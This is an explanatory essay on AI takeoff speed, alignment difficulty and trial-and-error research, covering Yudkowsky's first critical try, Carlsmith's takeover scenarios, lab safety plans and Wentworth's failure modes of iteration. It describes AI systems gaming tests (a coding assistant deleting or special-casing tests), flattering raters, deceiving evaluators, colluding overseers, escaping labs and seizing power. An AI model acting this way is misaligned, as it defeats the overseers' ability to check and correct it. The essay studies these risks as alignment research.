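# Takeoff speed, trial and error, and why alignment difficulty and available time are linked

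## What do takeoff speed, difficulty and available time mean?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to, and to keep doing so once it is capable enough to do serious harm. Nobody knows how hard this will be. Researchers mostly approach it the way engineers approach a new machine. They build a system, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. This process is called *iteration*, and it works only if people survive the failures and have some time between versions.

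The time available depends partly on the speed of AI *takeoff*, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. If takeoff lasts years, researchers may get many attempts and perhaps a *warning shot*, a survivable failure that reveals a danger before it becomes irreversible. If takeoff lasts days, or capability jumps suddenly, they may get only one attempt. That attempt is the *first critical try*, the first time an AI could take power irreversibly if its alignment has failed.

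Anyone estimating whether alignment research will succeed faces two unknowns, how hard the problem is and how long people will have to work on it. Estimating each separately and multiplying goes wrong if the worlds with plenty of time also tend to be the worlds where alignment is easy, or the worlds where it is hard. People in this debate have used the same words for different things for years, so it helps to define the terms before explaining why.

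### Timeline, takeoff speed and continuity

A *timeline* is the time from now until takeoff begins. *Takeoff speed* is how long takeoff lasts in calendar time. *Continuity* describes whether capability rises in small steps or in jumps.

The phrase "slow takeoff" has blurred all of these. The essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* puts much of the blame on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who popularised "slow" to mean a smooth takeoff. Listeners took it to mean "a long way off" or "taking a long time". The essay suggests that a smooth takeoff might even take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI that becomes useful early starts speeding up AI development early.

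A commenter on that essay uses an example to show that a long timeline is compatible with a short, continuous takeoff. Suppose that superintelligence takes a training run of 10³⁴ arithmetic operations, and that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³. Both numbers are enormous, so the timeline is long. But the takeoff is short, because superintelligence needs only about three times as much computation, an increase the commenter imagines developers achieving in a year by steady scaling. The commenter also points out that predicting a smooth, short takeoff finishing before 2029 meant predicting a long timeline in 2000 but means predicting a short one today, even though the predicted takeoff is the same.

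Some people favor the reverse combination, short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that many at the company thought this the safest of the four combinations. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI of roughly human breadth and ability.) The essay's main argument is that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. The essay does not fully endorse this argument, and one commenter objects that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology, so no company can simply choose a slow one.

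Timeline and takeoff speed are separate, but they may be related. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, remarks that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for it. *gradual take off implies shorter timelines* seems to conclude the opposite, but the two claims are compatible. The second claim holds fixed how difficult AGI is to build, in which case a gradual takeoff, with useful AI arriving early, brings AGI closer. Cotra does not hold that difficulty fixed. Somebody who learns that takeoff will be slow may also learn that AI progress is harder than it seemed, and so expect AGI later. Forgetting what else evidence about takeoff speed would reveal can cause the same mistake when thinking about alignment difficulty.

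Continuity is distinct from speed, and some methods depend more on continuity. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) observes in a footnote that a very fast but continuous takeoff might look like a jump to everyone outside the laboratories. Researchers inside them could still use each generation of AI to help oversee a slightly stronger one. In a real jump, there would be no intermediate generations to use this way.

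### How to measure the speed of a takeoff

The classic definition goes by the clock. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the time from human-level AI to superintelligence and divided it into bands, which AI Impacts lists: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Behind the bands is a simple relation, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* gives as

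$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff is fast if optimization power rises sharply, for example because AI helps with the research, while recalcitrance stays low.

The weakness of defining takeoff speed by elapsed time is that the result depends on when you say takeoff starts and ends. Cotra notes that the people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a mild version of AGI in mind. They put the start of takeoff early, so their takeoff looks long.

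Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output rather than by either milestone. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, then, the world goes through a period of extraordinary growth, with powerful AI already in use everywhere, before growth becomes explosive. A takeoff that is slow by this definition could still be over in a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

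Output may not change until after the events people care about, so it can be a misleading measure of takeoff. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth and the point of no return both result from AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. To accelerate the whole world economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace a great deal of human labour, and companies have to design products and build factories. A political takeover might need only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around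 1850.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, takes this further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends, because regulation and institutional inertia will keep AI out of most of the economy until it is strong enough to bypass them. Christiano was not persuaded and, by Kokotajlo's account, replied that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies can deploy one generation widely before a much better one exists.

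Kokotajlo grants that the point of no return could come after growth accelerates. The objection holds whichever comes first, as long as the two dates can be years apart, because output is then a poor guide to how long researchers have. This section is concerned with how long they have, so from here on takeoff speed means calendar time.

### A scale of difficulty

Difficulty is harder to quantify. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds on an informal picture by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic, in which alignment could be anything from very easy to impossible. The essay ranks these possibilities by what method would be sufficient to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world.

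At levels 1 to 3, shaping the system's behaviour is enough. At level 1, AI behaves sensibly almost by default. Level 2 requires reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Level 3 adds feedback written by AI, to cover cases the human raters would miss. Carelessness or a crude objective can still make things go badly wrong at these levels, but fixes usually last, and the follow-up essay *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) likens the work to ordinary debugging with higher stakes.

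From level 4 on, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. A system that earns perfect marks from human evaluators may have learned to predict what they like, and may act differently when nobody can check. Level 4 therefore requires scalable oversight, which uses AI help to let people supervise work they could not judge alone. At level 5, AI systems also do research to improve that oversight. At level 6, the overseers also need interpretability tools to detect signs of deception in the system's internal workings. At level 7 even those tools fail, but researchers can still contain the systems, so they can deliberately provoke misbehaviour and study its causes.

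At levels 8 to 10, experiments stop helping. Level 8 assumes a sudden jump in capability, so researchers must work out beforehand a theory of how AI systems generalise what they have learned. Level 9 requires replacing deep learning, the technique behind all the leading AI systems, with another way of building AI. At level 10, nothing works. The follow-up essay places the first critical try in these levels because what researchers learn from weak systems no longer carries over to strong ones.

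The scale only ranks levels of difficulty, and the original essay presents it as one person's attempt. It suggests that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. The follow-up adds that the effort needed for a given amount of progress rises faster at higher levels, as does the effort needed to check whether a method has worked. None of this is based on measurement, but the scale is useful because it makes people specify what they mean by "hard".

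The difficulty of alignment also depends on what the method has to achieve. One standard is that it should work on AI of any intelligence. A more modest standard, which the original essay attributes to the alignment researcher Jan Leike and colleagues, is that it should work on an AI that can automate alignment research, and that AI would then do the rest. Someone who adopts the modest standard can think the full problem is very hard and still expect success.

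### Intrinsic difficulty and difficulty in practice

Suppose alignment would take 2,000 researcher-years of work and 400 researchers are working on it, so they need five years. If takeoff reaches the first critical try in ten years, they finish with five years to spare, but if it does so in two, they fail, even though the problem is the same. *Intrinsic difficulty* is how much research alignment needs, whatever the deadline. *Difficulty in practice* is how hard it is to finish that research before it is needed, so it depends on how much time is available.

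The distinction comes from an exchange under the post *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed*. A commenter objected to the title, saying that difficulty in practice obviously depends on timeline and takeoff speed, but that intrinsic difficulty is correlated with them too. The post's author replied that how hard alignment is and how long people have are distinct concepts, which together determine a third, the chance of solving the problem in time. Both are right, because distinct concepts can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

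Separating difficulty from available time prevents some double counting. Someone who says "alignment is very hard, because takeoff will be fast" has already included the short deadline in their judgment of difficulty. If they then multiply a low chance of success by a low chance of having enough time, they count the deadline twice.

Here, *labour needed* is the research effort that alignment requires, and *labour available* is the effort people and their tools can make before the deadline. Research succeeds in time if labour available is at least as large as labour needed. The estimate depends on whether the two vary together.

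### Months, rounds and labour

Converting researcher-years to calendar years by simple division, as in that example, works only while people do the research at a steady pace. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) proposes measuring a takeoff by the useful alignment work that humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, instead of by real time. In one of its examples, automated programming makes every computer scientist 100 times as effective. A short takeoff in that world might allow more research than a long one without such help.

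Different measures of available time can give very different results. Consider a hypothetical takeoff that lasts six months, with 500 alignment researchers and two months needed for each round of training, testing and fixing a system. The researchers have time for three rounds and can do 250 researcher-years of work. If AI makes each of them 100 times as effective, the available labour rises to 25,000 researcher-years, which is fifty years of work at the old rate. But takeoff still lasts six months, and there may still be only three rounds if training runs and long tests take as long as before.

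Which count of available time matters depends on the *agenda*, meaning a line of technical alignment research with its own methods and idea of success. A mostly theoretical agenda may turn extra labour into progress quite directly, whereas one that relies on learning from the failures of successive systems needs rounds of trial and error. Regulators need calendar months, because drafting and passing a rule takes about as long however capable the software has become. The *returns to research labour* are the amount of progress that a given increase in research effort produces. If experiments are the bottleneck, a hundredfold increase in labour might produce very little progress.

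A commenter on *Redefining Fast Takeoff* objects that nobody knows how much work alignment requires or how effective researchers will be in a crisis, and would rather just ask for more clock time. The objection is fair as a point about measurement, but clock time, though easy to measure, may be almost no guide to how much research gets done.

When AI supplies the research labour, it has to be trustworthy enough to do the work. According to a reply under *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, if research is fully automated, the difficulty people face is aligning the AI researcher, not solving the problem they give it. Automation can therefore change how much labour is needed from humans as well as how much is available.

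### Two agendas at 50%

Suppose two research agendas each need a long takeoff to finish. The researchers on both say their chance of success is "50% if there is time", and they think a long takeoff is as likely as a short one. The obvious estimate for each agenda is half of 50%, or 25%.

The two answers have different grounds. The first agenda works if alignment is easy and fails if it is hard, and its researchers consider these equally likely. The second depends on a mathematical conjecture that is as likely to be true in an easy world as in a hard one. Suppose difficulty and available time are correlated, with alignment easy in 80% of the worlds with a long takeoff and 20% of those with a short one. Easy and hard are still equally likely overall, but the first agenda now succeeds in 80% of the half of worlds where it has time to finish, so its overall chance is 40%. If the two percentages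 are reversed, its chance is 10%. The second agenda's chance is 25% in every case.

The first group misinterpreted "if there is time". They pictured the world they expect on average and added years to it. They needed to estimate the chance of success in worlds where takeoff turns out to be long, which may differ from the average in other ways too. So it matters a good deal whether a long takeoff makes easy alignment more or less likely, and by how much.

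## How does a gradual takeoff allow trial and error?

In a gradual takeoff, researchers can be wrong several times and survive. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant, and its engineers notice that it sometimes deletes tests when a program fails them. They trace this to the training, which rewarded the assistant whenever no test failed. They change the reward and train again, and the deletions stop. They then build a slightly more capable model and check whether the fix still holds. Perhaps the new model leaves the tests alone but writes code that recognises them and returns the expected answers. The engineers have another failure to diagnose, but they now have a fair idea of what to look for.

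A round of iteration therefore includes diagnosing the failure and carrying the fix to the next, slightly stronger system, as well as building, observing and fixing. The diagnosis is easy to skip. Engineers who locked the test files without asking why the assistant deleted them would have had no reason to expect the second model's trick.

For trial and error to work, takeoff has to be slow enough to allow several rounds before a failure could be fatal. It also has to be continuous enough that each system resembles the one before, because otherwise fixes for the old system may be useless on the new one.

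### The value of another round

Let *q* be the chance that a round produces a fix that works, and *N* the number of rounds that fit in before the first critical try. If the rounds are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so

$$P(\text{a working fix}) = 1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If *q* = 0.2 and each round takes two months, a 24-month takeoff has room for twelve rounds and a 93% chance of finding a fix. A four-month takeoff has room for two rounds and a 36% chance. With a single try, the chance is 20%. These inputs are invented, but the diminishing returns are general. The second round adds 16 percentage points and the twelfth adds less than two, so a couple of extra months raise the chance of finding a fix far more in a short takeoff than in a long one.

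The 93% is too optimistic, mostly because real rounds are not independent. The researchers' 20% may partly reflect doubt about whether their whole approach can work. Suppose they think it equally likely that the approach has a 40% chance of success in each round and that it has no chance at all. Their first try still has a 20% chance of success, but their chance of succeeding within twelve rounds falls to just under 50%, because there is a 50% chance that they spend the two years on an approach that cannot work. Trying a different approach after a few failures would recover some of the difference.

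The formula also assumes that researchers can tell a failed fix from a working one. If half of all failed fixes seem to work, and researchers stop at the first fix that seems to work, their chance of finding one that actually works never rises above one in three, however long takeoff lasts.

Assuming a constant *q* is a simplification that errs in the other direction, because it implies that researchers learn nothing from a failure except that one more idea was wrong. In practice, a well-understood failure should make the next attempt better.

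### Losing slowness or continuity alone

Success requires finding a fix that also works on the first system that could take power. The chance of success is therefore the chance of finding a fix times *s*, the chance that the fix works on that system. Suppose *s* is 0.95 when the last step up in capability is small, and 0.3 when it is large.

| | Small last step | Jump at the last step |
|---|---|---|
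| 24 months, twelve rounds | 88% | 28% |
| Four months, two rounds | 34% | 11% |

With these numbers, a slow takeoff that ends in a jump is about as bad as a fast, smooth one. A jump does much less harm if it comes early, while AI is still too weak to do anything irreversible, because people can then study the surprising new system and carry on.

Two historical examples in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, roughly match the two bad cases. NASA had nearly eight years between the approval of the Mars Observer probe and its launch in 1992, along with experience from earlier probes and the means to test equipment in a vacuum. It lost contact with the probe three days before the planned entry into Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines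 during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had plenty of time for testing, but no test on the ground could reproduce those eleven months.

France in 1940 had the opposite problem. The German invasion was continuous, with one battalion crossing the border after another, and in principle the French could have learned from the first how to meet the rest. Their commanders expected the Germans to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forests, which would have been long enough to move troops there. The Germans came through too quickly for that, so the French commanders could see what was happening but had no time to act on it.

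### What makes a try critical

Yudkowsky's original claim is that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody could learn from a failure on that try because it would kill everybody. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, and he does not say that alignment is beyond human ability.

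The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that the existence of a first critical try implies little by itself. Your first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, since you could not learn from the mistake if the water were poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. On Carlsmith's reading, much of the worry about AI is that no such practice will be similar enough, and this needs its own argument beyond the fact that there is a first critical try.

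Carlsmith says a try becomes critical when AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on AI being unable to do this and must rely on it choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

A single AI agent has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other agent. Most stories of AI takeover involve this kind of advantage, and Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent it and should try. They would have to keep the rest of the world, including its other AI systems, strong enough to stop any one agent.

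A group of agents has a *coordination* advantage if its members could take over together and are able to coordinate. This advantage is harder to prevent because the natural way to restrain one superhuman agent is with others. A company might need AI security against AI hackers and AI overseers for AI assistants, and these guards might all act together. People could try to block the channels agents would use to coordinate, or rely more on non-agent tools that humans can check. Carlsmith doubts that this will work for long against highly superintelligent systems.

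The other two kinds require no coordination. In a *short-term correlation* advantage, humanity would lose control if enough agents sought power separately within a short period. Blocking communication does not prevent this, because a war or natural disaster might tempt many systems at once, or one agent's visible attempt might set off others. In a *long-term correlation* advantage, separate attempts could add up to disempowerment even if spread over a long period. Carlsmith considers this easier to prevent than the short-term kind, because people have longer to respond to each attempt. If one agent escapes from a laboratory six months before another, people may have regained full control by the second escape. This is much less likely if the escapes are days apart.

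Besides allowing more rounds of trial and error, a slow takeoff makes it less likely that one system gets far enough ahead to have a unilateral advantage, and it gives people longer to deal with isolated failures. But it also gives companies and armies longer to build AI into everything they do, which is how the other kinds of advantage arise. A gradual takeoff probably does more to change the first critical try than to remove it.

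It may also be hard to tell when the critical try is happening. Carlsmith notes that an attempted takeover has some probability of success, so there may be a series of systems with steadily better odds and no clear first one that could take over. A commenter on his essay adds that people could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage. They might start a process, such as handing most research to AI, and then be unable or unwilling to stop it when it goes badly.

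### One try or many?

The usual reply to Yudkowsky is that many non-critical tries come before the first critical one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that people must get the first critical try right, but rejects the idea that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of shifting between these two claims. Another reply, quoted in the comments under *Irretrievability*, is that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise dealing with deception.

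Yudkowsky answers in the 2026 essay that a project can involve many attempts at its parts but only one at the whole. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but the founders usually get one chance at the company. France tried several things before 1940, but together they made up one attempt at surviving the war. He accepts that earlier experience helps, since the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without it, but he denies that it will help enough. He argues that safe experiments are a poor test of the real situation because they are safe, just as lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion.

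*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes the period when AI cannot kill everyone ("Before") from the period when it can ("After"). It compares testing an AI in the first period to making your colleague Bob mock dictator of your town to see whether he should be dictator of your country. If Bob behaves well, you have learned little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople were watching and could have thrown him out. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing that it has a real chance to take over, but they would then be testing an AI weak enough to fall for the trick, and the AI they are worried about will not be. To predict the stronger AI's behavior from the weaker one's, they need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they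 cannot fully test that theory beforehand either.

This seems to me the best argument on Yudkowsky's side, because it holds even if capabilities grow gradually. Two successive systems could be almost equal in ability and yet only the second could take over, so what AI can get away with might change abruptly even if nothing else does. Carlsmith's point about odds weakens the argument a little. If the chance of a successful takeover rises gradually, some system may attempt one at poor odds and fail visibly. But a more patient system would wait for good odds, and its behaviour would then change suddenly even though the odds rose gradually.

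*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) questions whether there is a single threshold. The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a greater reward but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung is the top. The essay replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a world, and that the book's stories of accidents leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home. The omission matters because those successes show engineers carrying lessons from one machine to the next. The appeal to experience is weaker, because a climber who has not reached the top rung has had the same experience whether or not it explodes. The record of AI development can show how well fixes have carried over between ordinary models, which is some evidence about the last step but not a direct test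 of it.

The two sides agree on more than their heated argument suggests. Both think there is, or may well be, a first critical try, and that people will learn something before it. A commenter under *Irretrievability* says the remaining disagreement is quantitative, about how much of that learning transfers (*s* in the notation above), and doubts that arguments like Yudkowsky's can settle it. I agree. The Mars Observer shows that *s* can be well below 1 even for serious engineers who know the physics, and the moon landing shows that it can be high enough to succeed, but we can't infer the value of *s* for AI from either example.

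### Using each generation to align the next

As long as takeoff is continuous, researchers might improve their chances on the last step by using each AI they trust to help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, which gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, says this plan assumes that building an AI that can help with alignment is much easier than solving alignment, and that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it. The helpers need only be good at a narrow kind of work, and since they are older models, researchers don't need to build more dangerous ones to get their help. The assumption about checking is probably the most doubtful. One commenter thinks that people can evaluate AI while they are at least somewhat smarter than it, but sees no way to do so afterwards.

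*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more optimistic version, which starts from AI systems that are about as capable as human researchers. Aligning superintelligence is harder than the problem people face today, but these systems would not face it all at once. Their first task might be to build a slightly more capable successor that they can still trust, which is quite similar to the task people had in building them. They could reuse whatever methods worked to align them, or look for better ones.

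Small steps reduce the risk of each handover, but they also mean more handovers. Suppose it takes ten generations to get to superintelligence. If each has a 95% chance of passing its alignment on intact, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. When the risk of one big step is low, dividing it into ten small ones helps only if each carries less than roughly a tenth of that risk. Defenders of the plan can reply that this calculation is too pessimistic because people can go back and repeat a bad handover, but they can do so only if somebody notices it.

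But the AI doing the checking may be the part that has gone wrong. Yudkowsky's essay also gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers built so that they could correct its software from Earth. In 1982, after it had spent six years on Mars, they sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they could never send another update. An AI that helps with alignment is likewise part of the system for correcting mistakes, so a mistake in it is harder to correct than a mistake elsewhere.

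### What the laboratories assume

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published plans that depend on continuity, and DeepMind's is more exact. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with the computing power, research effort and data put into them. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to making all human work obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. Without such jumps, they can test their methods as capabilities grow and prepare for the next several increases in scale, leaving more powerful systems for later.

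Trial and error can still work when some capabilities improve suddenly, as long as the model does not go straight from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. These surprises also have to be rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and limited to a narrow skill, since a system that is suddenly good at one thing will usually be held back by its weaker skills.

The assumption concerns inputs and deliberately leaves out calendar time. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will automate AI research and set off a runaway acceleration, leaving people very little time to react. They are counting on each system to resemble the last, but not on a slow takeoff. They expect to make up for the lost time by having AI do more of the safety work. Progress that looks sudden in calendar time might then look normal relative to the amount of thinking that went into preparing for it.

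But if training and testing take as long as before, extra thinking does not add rounds, so AI assistants would have to raise *q*, the chance that each round succeeds. Twelve ordinary rounds give a 93% chance of at least one success, and *q* would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.74 for two rounds to match that.

The paper's evidence for continuity comes partly from the history of technology, where large jumps are rare, and partly from benchmarks. In one study it cites, researchers could predict scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct, and the two they describe involved increases in computing power of about tenfold or more. This is reasonable evidence against enormous jumps, but it is less reassuring about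 moderate ones, because a 20-point error is large for a plan that depends on predicting what models will be able to do.

The paper also says that continuity could fail after a model's release. Somebody outside the company might discover a technique that gets much more out of the model, suddenly giving users capabilities that had never been through safety testing. A wholly new way of building AI would be a bigger problem and would force DeepMind to reconsider its approach. The plan covers AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for future work. It could therefore achieve its aims without reaching the step that worries Yudkowsky most.

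OpenAI's plan relies more on releasing products. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It thought it could only practise for that moment, so it treated GPT-2 with great caution and at first withheld it, though the model was very weak by later standards. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore uses *iterative deployment*, releasing each system, seeing what people do with it and applying what it learns to the next.

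This approach needs time as well as continuous progress. Users take a while to find out what a model does, and OpenAI also wants society to have time to adapt. If the next model arrives before people have learned from the last one, the releases are of little use for trial and error.

OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that the idea of using greater intelligence to align superintelligence is not yet proven. It also says that some future models may be too risky to release in the ordinary way. It might then restrict them to trusted users, or keep them inside the company and release tools they had developed. In 2023, OpenAI had already said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

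Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that its new statement tilts it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This standard might do limited harm for most of a gradual takeoff, because people can survive a mistaken release and learn from it. But it would be the wrong standard at the first critical try, because the takeover itself could be the incontrovertible evidence.

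## When does trial and error fail even in a slow takeoff?

A round of trial and error helps only if it shows researchers what went wrong. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives several reasons to doubt that it will. The two well-known reasons are that capability may jump and that an AI may behave well to deceive the people testing it. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, counts these among the most immediately dangerous failures but not the most robust ones. Most of his essay is about more mundane problems that require neither a jump nor a deceptive AI, and that could make trial and error fail in a takeoff of any length.

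### Why a test may teach nothing

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. Some developers fix bugs, but writing programs that fail silently is easier. Soon the dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and nobody fixes the remaining bugs because nobody at the company sees them.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works the same way. Raters reward answers that look good, so training removes the faults they notice and favours the ones they systematically miss. Selection is enough to cause this, even if the model is neither clever nor deceitful. One of the failures he considers most likely is that a company sees a problem, trains the model until the problem is no longer noticeable, and assumes it is fixed.

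Companies routinely reward people for hiding problems, and Wentworth argues that such problems often come out only in a disaster. He says civilisation has survived this because it was hard for any disaster to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. The record on AI is a little better than his argument suggests. One would expect human ratings to encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, but people noticed it anyway. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) lists it among the faults severe enough to force companies to roll back models.

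Sometimes nothing hides the problem, but people don't know to look for it. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for their garage. It works, and they publish the plans, but they never think to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. They would have found out if they had asked the model. More tests of the generator would not have helped, because it works as intended.

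Asking an AI what to worry about doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which to the lord looks like running water through a heap of dung. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the process is a ceremony that lets the enemy see his defences from afar. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, even if they debate. To find out by experiment, he would have to mix explosives in his own backyard on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. He could believe an adviser he knew to be aligned, but building such an adviser is what alignment researchers are trying to do.

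Wentworth's historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. Laboratory tests could not reveal the harm because it appeared only after decades of large-scale use. A takeoff of a few years would be too short to discover a fault like that, and extra research labour from AI might not speed up the discovery much.

The last problem, which Wentworth quotes from Christiano, is that sometimes no quick result tells you whether you have succeeded. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different approaches and keeping the ones that work, but trial and error isn't enough to help him figure out whether he *should* vote for her. Similarly, a drop in reported crime doesn't show whether the police prevented crimes or discouraged people from reporting them.

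Here researchers get feedback in every round, but on the wrong thing, so extra rounds may do harm. Each round makes the system better at raising the score, and the score becomes a worse guide to what people wanted. Christiano expects people to patch their measures for a while, until the system is too complex for them to understand. They might then lose control gradually, without ever all agreeing that something has gone wrong. Wentworth sees this as the core reason to doubt iteration in alignment. Engineers in other fields usually know what they want, whereas in alignment finding that out is a central part of the problem.

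### What poor visibility does to the odds

Let *d* be the chance that a round reveals the problem in a form that researchers recognise. They can attempt a fix only when it does, so a round succeeds with probability *dq*, and the chance of finding a working fix within *N* rounds is

$$P(\text{a working fix}) = 1 - (1 - dq)^N$$

With *q* = 0.2 as before and *d* = 0.25, twelve rounds give a 46% chance instead of 93%, and two rounds give about 10% instead of 36%. Getting back to 93% would take about 52 rounds, or nearly nine years at two months each.

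This formula assumes that each round gives researchers a new chance to notice a problem they missed before. Most of Wentworth's examples don't fit that assumption. Testing the generator again does not make anyone more likely to ask about bombs. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-four chance that researchers can see the problem in every round, and a three-in-four chance that they never see it.

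| | Two rounds | Twelve rounds | 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | 36% | 93% | over 99% |
| 25% chance of seeing it in each round | 10% | 46% | 71% |
| 25% chance that it is visible at all | 9% | 23% | 25% |

In the last row, doubling the takeoff from 12 rounds to 24 adds less than two percentage points. A new inspection method that raised the chance of seeing the problem at all from 25% to 50% would add far more, bringing the 12-round figure to 47%. A slow takeoff therefore helps little with problems researchers can't see, unless they use the time to develop better inspection methods.

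### Should research concentrate on the worlds where iteration fails?

Wentworth thinks that if iteration can handle alignment, people probably survive anyway. The worlds where AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds where iteration fails, so he thinks research should aim at those.

Wentworth's advice doesn't follow from the premises alone. Suppose iteration works in 60% of worlds, where the chance of survival is 90%, and fails in the other 40%, where it is 10%. The total risk is 42%, and most of it, 36 points, comes from the worlds where iteration fails, as Wentworth says. But if a research programme can remove either a tenth of the risk where iteration works or a hundredth of the risk where it fails, the first option reduces total risk by 0.6 points and the second by 0.36. With these invented figures, Wentworth's advice is right only if the share of risk that research can remove where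 iteration fails is at least a sixth of the share it can remove where iteration works. A commenter who raises this objection adds that technical fields usually progress by iteration, which is a reason to expect other methods to be less effective.

The same commenter points out that iteration works better in some fields than in others, depending on how soon feedback arrives, how good it is and how often people can try again. Researchers can also recast a problem to get more feedback. For example, it seems hard to test ways of making an AI report what it knows when people can't check the answer, but researchers have framed the problem so that they can propose toy solutions and look for counterexamples.

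Wentworth largely accepts this. He replies that making hidden things visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and the central reason interpretability is valuable. Doing so raises *d*, which helps wherever failures are hard to see, so the two sides need not disagree much about what to do next.

His premise that people probably survive wherever iteration works is doubtful too. Somebody still has to do the iterating, and a company in a race may skip it. The fix may also become obvious only after the failure. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, some seventy years after the first commercial steam pump. He is said to have left out the brakes, which no pump had needed, and to have driven it into a wall. If the chance of survival in the easier worlds is 70% instead of 90%, their share of the total risk in the example rises from a seventh to a third.

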